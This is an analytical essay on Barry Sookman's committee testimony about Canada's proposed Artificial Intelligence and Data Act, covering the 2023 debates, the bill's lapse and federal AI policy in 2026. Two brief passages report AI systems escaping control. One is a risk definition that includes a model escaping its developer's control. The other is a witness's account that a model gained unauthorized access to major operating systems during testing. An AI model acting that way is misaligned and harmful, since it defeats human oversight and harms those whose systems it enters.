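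In December he suggested that the UK's decision not to legislate "may well be the reason" that Microsoft was spending £2.5 billion on data centres there and not in the EU. He gave no evidence that regulation had affected Microsoft's choice, and he did not tell the committee of any company that had threatened to leave Canada or withhold a model because of AIDA.

These predictions are also somewhat at odds with his complaint that AIDA's effects were unknowable. A few weeks after the hearing, he wrote that it would "very likely" impede innovation, when most of the detailed rules were still missing. A safer claim is that the uncertainty itself could put off investors, who couldn't estimate what compliance would cost.

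The government used the same argument in reverse. With no more evidence than Sookman had, Champagne said in his letter to the committee that failing to pass AIDA would leave companies uncertain about the rules and make Canada unattractive to investors.

### General-purpose systems and models

The amendments gave Sookman something more definite to criticise because they added two subjects that the original bill had not mentioned. One was the *general-purpose system*, an AI system designed to be used or adapted for many purposes in many fields. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess the harm it could foreseeably cause, reduce the risks, test whether those measures worked, build in features for human oversight, and get a qualified outsider to check its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would also have had to make its best efforts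 to ensure that people could identify the output as AI-generated.

Sookman compared this with the political agreement that EU negotiators had just reached on their AI Act. Under that agreement, companies offering general-purpose models would mostly have to give information to the businesses building on those models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Heavier duties would apply only to models that carried "systemic risks", which initially meant those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. He thought this threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. AIDA had no such threshold, so a small company with a modest general-purpose model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI.

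This was his most concrete evidence that Canada was going further than its partners, but he weakened it by stretching the definition of a general-purpose system. His examples included fitness apps and logo generators, which don't seem to be designed for "many fields". The amendments would also have allowed regulations to treat different kinds of general-purpose systems differently. The government could have set lighter rules for small models, although companies would have had to wait for the regulations to find out. He also acknowledged that the EU text wasn't final.

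The other new subject was the *machine learning model*, the part of an AI system that has learned patterns from data. Anyone supplying a model for use in a high-impact system would have had to put measures in place for the data used to develop it, reduce the risk of bias, and write a "model card" describing it. Sookman called this a major departure from the EU's approach, which "does not directly target models themselves". That can't be quite right, since he had just described the EU's duties for general-purpose models, but AIDA did go further by also covering small, specialised models.

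He feared that these duties would fall on researchers and volunteers who share their models freely, whom the EU planned to exempt from most of its rules. The text gave them some protection, because the duties applied only to models supplied in the course of trade for use in a high-impact system. Research on its own would not have triggered them.

But another provision in the amendments would have helped his argument more. A company selling a high-impact system would have had to ensure that any model inside it met AIDA's standards, even if AIDA had never applied to the model's developer. The firm with the job-ranking software might have built it on an American model or a free one from the internet. It would then have needed to know how the developer had handled its training data and the risk of bias. If the developer wouldn't say, the firm might not have been able to use the model. Nothing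 he told the committee was nearly as specific about how AIDA could have cut Canadian companies off from foreign technology.

He also overlooked an amendment that addressed one of his complaints. In January he had complained that AIDA's rules on anonymized data overlapped with the CPPA's, and in December he wrote that the amendments had not dealt with this. The amendments had replaced the section containing those rules with a duty to tell people when they might mistake an AI system for a human.

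### Thomasen's case for a stronger law

Thomasen also wanted AIDA rethought, but she wanted it to protect more people from more kinds of harm. She represented the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), which works for the equality of women, girls, and trans and non-binary people. LEAF's written submission made five recommendations with suggested wording.

LEAF wanted the definition of harm to include harm to groups. One of its examples was an eating disorder clinic that replaced its frontline workers with a chatbot after they voted to form a union. AIDA's definition would have covered the workers' lost income and any psychological injury to patients who got bad advice, but not the effect on workers as a group, including those elsewhere who might now be afraid to organise.

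Thomasen also wanted AIDA to address proxies, facts that stand in for a characteristic such as race. A hiring system with no data on race might still reject applicants from certain postal codes, with much the same result as rejecting them by race. AIDA already covered output that discriminates "directly or indirectly", which might have included discrimination by proxy, but an explicit reference would have made this clear.

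Her other main proposal was privacy and equity audits with public results. She argued that developers often fail to foresee how their systems will discriminate, and that journalists, experts or the people affected usually discover it later. AIDA's audits would not have solved this problem, because they required reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and the reports went to the regulator.

An audit is also the kind of expense that Sookman thought small companies couldn't afford. Thomasen told MPs that concerns about resources should not stop them from preventing as much harm as possible, and she suggested that the government help companies develop the expertise. She thought protecting people would also be good for the industry, because the public resists technologies that seem to benefit a few people and harm everyone else. She didn't estimate what the audits would cost, and like Sookman,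 she was predicting how people would react to a law whose details nobody had seen.

The amendments included only a small part of what she wanted. The cabinet would have had to consider effects on society when it changed the list of high-impact uses, but the definition of harm still covered only individuals.

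## What came of his advice to start again, and what did he tell the committee in 2026?

Brian Masse asked Sookman in November 2023 what the committee should do once the missing amendments arrived. According to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Sookman's "strong recommendation" was for the government to set AIDA aside, study the changes and introduce "a proper bill". He thought the changes needed a year or more of study, but said "we won't lose any time" because the government already expected to spend two years on the regulations.

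Sookman's timeline doesn't really work. If Parliament had passed AIDA in mid-2024, the regulations would have been ready in mid-2026. If the government had spent 2024 on a study instead, it might have introduced a new bill in early 2025. Bill C-27 was still in committee 17 months after its introduction. At that pace, the new bill would also have been in committee in mid-2026, with any regulations still to come. Sookman could have been right only if Parliament had moved much faster and the new act had contained most of the rules itself. He did want a more detailed act, but MPs usually need longer to debate one.

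### The case for passing it anyway

Three weeks before Sookman testified, Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto law professor on the government's AI advisory council, gave the committee nearly the opposite advice. In *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023), she urged Parliament to enact AIDA as soon as possible, though she thought it had "critical flaws". She approved of leaving most of the detail to regulations, which can be more technical than an act and are easier to change. She also wanted the commissioner to stay under the minister. She argued that the job would involve political trade-offs and that an independent commissioner would probably pay more attention to harms than to innovation.

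She did share Sookman's dislike of the two-year wait, which she thought would undo most of the benefits of a flexible law. Her solution was the *safe harbour*, a temporary rule that protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. Suppose a lender wants to use an AI model to decide on loan applications but doesn't know how much it must do to prevent bias. Under a safe harbour, the lender could go ahead if it showed the model was equally accurate across a defined set of demographic groups, and the government could change the standard later. This was a better answer to the delay than Sookman's, but it assumed that officials who needed two years to write regulations could write good safe harbours much faster.

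Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, was worried about time for a different reason. He told MPs in February 2024 that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He said that an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than no law, and better than waiting too long for one (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). He too had noticed the two-year gap, and he wanted some duties to apply as soon as the act passed, including requirements that developers of the most capable systems register them with the government and report on their safety measures. Hadfield had also proposed a registry, for models roughly at or above GPT-4's level.

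Conservative MP Rick Perkins disagreed with this reasoning. He said Parliament takes five to ten years to revisit a law, so it shouldn't pass a bad one and give the department "a blank cheque". That's a fair worry, but Parliament's slowness is also a reason to leave the details to regulations.

Alexandre Shee, a lawyer and AI company executive, told the committee in December 2023 that it should pass the act with "significant amendments". His main concern was the people who collect and label the data used to train AI. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 102* (2023), he cited a magazine report about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did tasks for as little as one cent each. Shee wanted companies to disclose how they obtained this work, as Canadian law already required for forced and child labour in other supply chains. When Masse raised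 the idea of scrapping AIDA and starting again, Shee said he preferred a law that set a basic framework to build on.

### The other people who wanted it gone

At the same meeting, Bianca Wylie of the consultancy Digital Public asked MPs to strike AIDA from the bill. She wanted to hold them to account for "the false sense that something is better than nothing". She said the government had never explained what problem AIDA was meant to solve, and should have begun by asking people who work in banking, health care and other fields what was going wrong. Sookman would probably have agreed with much of this.

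Ana Brandusescu, a researcher at McGill University, wanted several departments to redraft AIDA with the public's help. Perkins said the minister had talked about 300 consultations, all held after he introduced the bill. By Perkins's count of the minister's list, 216 were "basically with big business" and 28 were with academics.

Civil society groups and academics made similar complaints in letters to Champagne in 2023 and 2024. They asked him to take AIDA out of the bill because the government had drafted it without consulting the public and it did too little to protect human rights. Many of these critics wanted a tougher law. Brandusescu, for instance, wanted it to cover police and national security agencies and to protect workers, so her call for a redraft did not support the lighter approach Sookman preferred.

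Other researchers thought further delay was the bigger danger. Ashley Casovan, who had led work on the federal government's own rules for automated decisions, was one of more than 70 researchers who signed a letter in April 2023 asking the government to move ahead with AIDA. She told the committee she still held that view.

Sookman kept criticizing the amended bill in his June 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, but his advice on timing seems to have changed around then. The Conservative MP Ted Falk later reminded him of his 2024 advice that Canada would be wisest to wait and see, and to watch countries such as the United States and the UK. Sookman didn't dispute this. It differs from what he had told Masse, because Canada couldn't wait to see what other countries did and also promise to lose no time.

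### How the bill died

The committee began voting on Bill C-27 clause by clause in spring 2024, starting with the privacy part. It never reached AIDA because MPs disagreed about the new privacy tribunal, among other things. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session and any government bill that hasn't passed, so AIDA lapsed along with the privacy acts.

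MPs never accepted or rejected Sookman's advice. All the criticism may have made the government less eager to pass AIDA or to reintroduce it later, but there is no evidence that his testimony stopped it. If the committee had settled its argument about privacy sooner, an amended AIDA might have become law despite his objections.

### Back before the committee

Sookman returned on 1 June 2026. Canada had a new prime minister, Mark Carney, and the committee was studying AI in the country's strategic industries. The other two witnesses on his panel came from the space industry and got most of the questions. When his five minutes ran out, Sookman said he was about to speak about Pope Leo and was sure that would earn him another 30 seconds, but he was not given the extra time. He published his full text the next day in *AI Regulation in Canada* (Sookman, 2026).

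His most useful new evidence was about contracts. Companies usually build and supply AI systems through agreements among many parties in several countries. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 041* (2026), he said that "specific or prospective laws like AIDA" make these agreements much slower to negotiate. Sometimes the process "just grinds to a halt" because the parties can't agree on who bears which risks, which standards apply, or which duties each company must pass on to its suppliers.

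The firm with the job-ranking software, for instance, would want the American developer of its underlying model to make promises about the training data and to pay if those promises were false. The developer has bigger customers elsewhere and may refuse.

In 2023 Sookman had mostly offered predictions, but in 2026 he described negotiations from his own practice. He named no clients, as you'd expect of a lawyer, and gave no figures, so we can't tell how many deals AIDA delayed. His evidence also fits his earlier advice badly. For two and a half years, these negotiations took place while AIDA was pending and nobody knew what it would require. Either a clear law or a decision not to legislate would have reduced that uncertainty, but his 2023 proposal to study the issue for another year or two and then introduce a new bill would have prolonged it.

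Falk asked what he had found most egregious in Bill C-27. Sookman repeated his complaints about regulations and the industry department, and added that the government had introduced the bill without consulting the public. He said AIDA "tried to regulate the technology as opposed to regulating the uses". That was less true of the amended version, which listed high-impact uses, though some of its new duties applied to the technology itself. He still wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields.

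He said Canada's best approach was to promote innovation "rather than to introduce an AI bill", because countries had not agreed on a model for one. He would allow narrower laws on specific harms. In 2023 he had asked for a proper bill, but by 2026 he no longer wanted a general one, at least for now.

Sookman had also warned in 2023 that AIDA might cut Canadian companies off from American technology. Ewan Reid, the chief executive of the space company Mission Control, told the committee that his company had recently lost access to an American service it used to train its models. This happened because OpenAI bought the supplier and then shut the service down, not because of Canadian law.

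The Liberal MP Dominique O'Rourke gave Sookman a chance to set out the recommendations he had run out of time for, but he talked about data ownership instead. Canadian law doesn't make clear whether anyone can own data that an AI system has largely shaped, such as processed satellite images, and he suggested a new legal right similar to the one the EU created for databases. The idea is reasonable, though slightly surprising because he had just used the EU as a warning about AI regulation.

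### Does regulation make people use AI?

Sookman also disputed a common argument for AI laws, that regulation builds trust and so leads people to use the technology. AIDA's preamble had called trust "key" to the growth of the digital economy. Brian Gallant, head of the industry group Space Canada, told the same panel that successful adoption would require safeguards and trust. Sookman said that people and organizations worry about AI's reliability but use it anyway, and that their use had grown in Canada, the UK and the United States without AI-specific legislation.

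In January 2023, Sookman wrote that law can build trust in AI. By 2026, he doubted that this added trust does much to increase adoption, and he called the EU "a perfect example" of a place where AI regulation had brought no such benefit. The two views are compatible, because a law could make people more comfortable with AI even if most of them would have used it anyway.

Figures from 2025 support part of this. Statistics Canada found that 12.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year to the second quarter of 2025, double the share a year earlier. AIDA died during that year, so adoption didn't depend on a federal AI law. But Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, just as the EU's AI Act was starting to take effect. That makes it harder to argue that regulation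 had stopped European companies from adopting AI, though the higher European figure doesn't mean that regulation helped, because the Canadian survey included smaller firms. Cost may matter more than trust or law. Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, read out a newspaper report from that day about companies such as Microsoft and Uber cutting their AI budgets because of the expense.

Sookman's own example was the legal profession. He pointed out in his written text that lawyers have invested heavily in AI even though it sometimes invents facts and cases. But lawyers already work under strict professional rules and can be disciplined for filing a brief that cites invented cases. Their clients also know who is responsible when something goes wrong. The example shows that a profession can adopt AI without an AI law, but it is weak evidence about fields where nobody is clearly accountable.

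### His exception for the most powerful systems

Sookman made one large exception. He told MPs that caution was warranted with "increasingly autonomous frontier systems" that could create catastrophic risks, and with AI that controls critical infrastructure. (Frontier systems are the most advanced ones.) His written text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

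- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

He cited three state laws that deal with such dangers. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets safety, testing and reporting duties for developers of advanced models. Montana's SB 212 requires anyone who controls critical infrastructure with AI to have a risk management policy based on recognized standards.

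He liked American state laws as models because many companies already have to comply with them, so similar Canadian rules would cost them little extra. He wasn't recommending any particular law, but his longer list of examples included laws on algorithmic discrimination and "high-impact automated decision-making", two of AIDA's main subjects. If Parliament had copied every law on that list, Canada would have regulated much of what AIDA was meant to cover, through several acts instead of one.

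The exception also conflicts with his principle of regulating uses through existing bodies. The California and New York laws place duties on developers because of what their models might do, regardless of how customers use them. A bank regulator can check how a bank uses a model, but it isn't the obvious body to decide whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. Canada would probably need a central regulator with technical staff for that.

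The danger was less remote than it had been in 2023. Bengio had told MPs in 2024 to expect systems that could be used for serious cyberattacks, perhaps a year or two after the problem of AI disinformation. On the panel after Sookman's, Samuel Buteau of the non-profit ControlAI described Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced in April 2026. He said it had gained unauthorized access to every major operating system and web browser during testing, and that Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public. Buteau wanted Canada to lead an international coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, which goes far beyond anything Sookman proposed.

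### Federal AI law in December 2026

The government hasn't introduced a successor to AIDA. On 4 June 2026, three days after Sookman spoke, it published a national AI strategy. Ha (2026) reported in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that the strategy concentrated on jobs, sovereignty and getting more people to use AI. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

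A new privacy bill followed later that month (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). In October, Carney appointed a council of researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders to advise on AI (Kervin, 2026, *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI*). The industry committee doesn't appear to have reported on the study for which it heard Sookman. By the start of December, MPs from several parties were interested in setting up a separate committee on AI (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*).

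The bill that comes closest to regulating AI is C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June. It would ban social media accounts for children under 16 and create a Digital Safety Commission. It would also require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

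The government's strategy to promote AI and its bill aimed at particular harms, including harms to children online, are close to what Sookman recommended on 1 June. He can't take much credit for either, because the government must have done most of the work before it heard from him. MPs already expected the strategy that week, and the bill arrived nine days after he spoke.

The government has also moved away from his advice to leave most regulation to existing sector bodies. In September, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised a tech super-regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*).

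The heritage committee was still studying C-34 in early December, and the bill has revived his oldest complaint. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objected that it leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. One MP defended this in the House debate by saying that a bill settling them all would run to 1,500 pages, a claim Geist found implausible.
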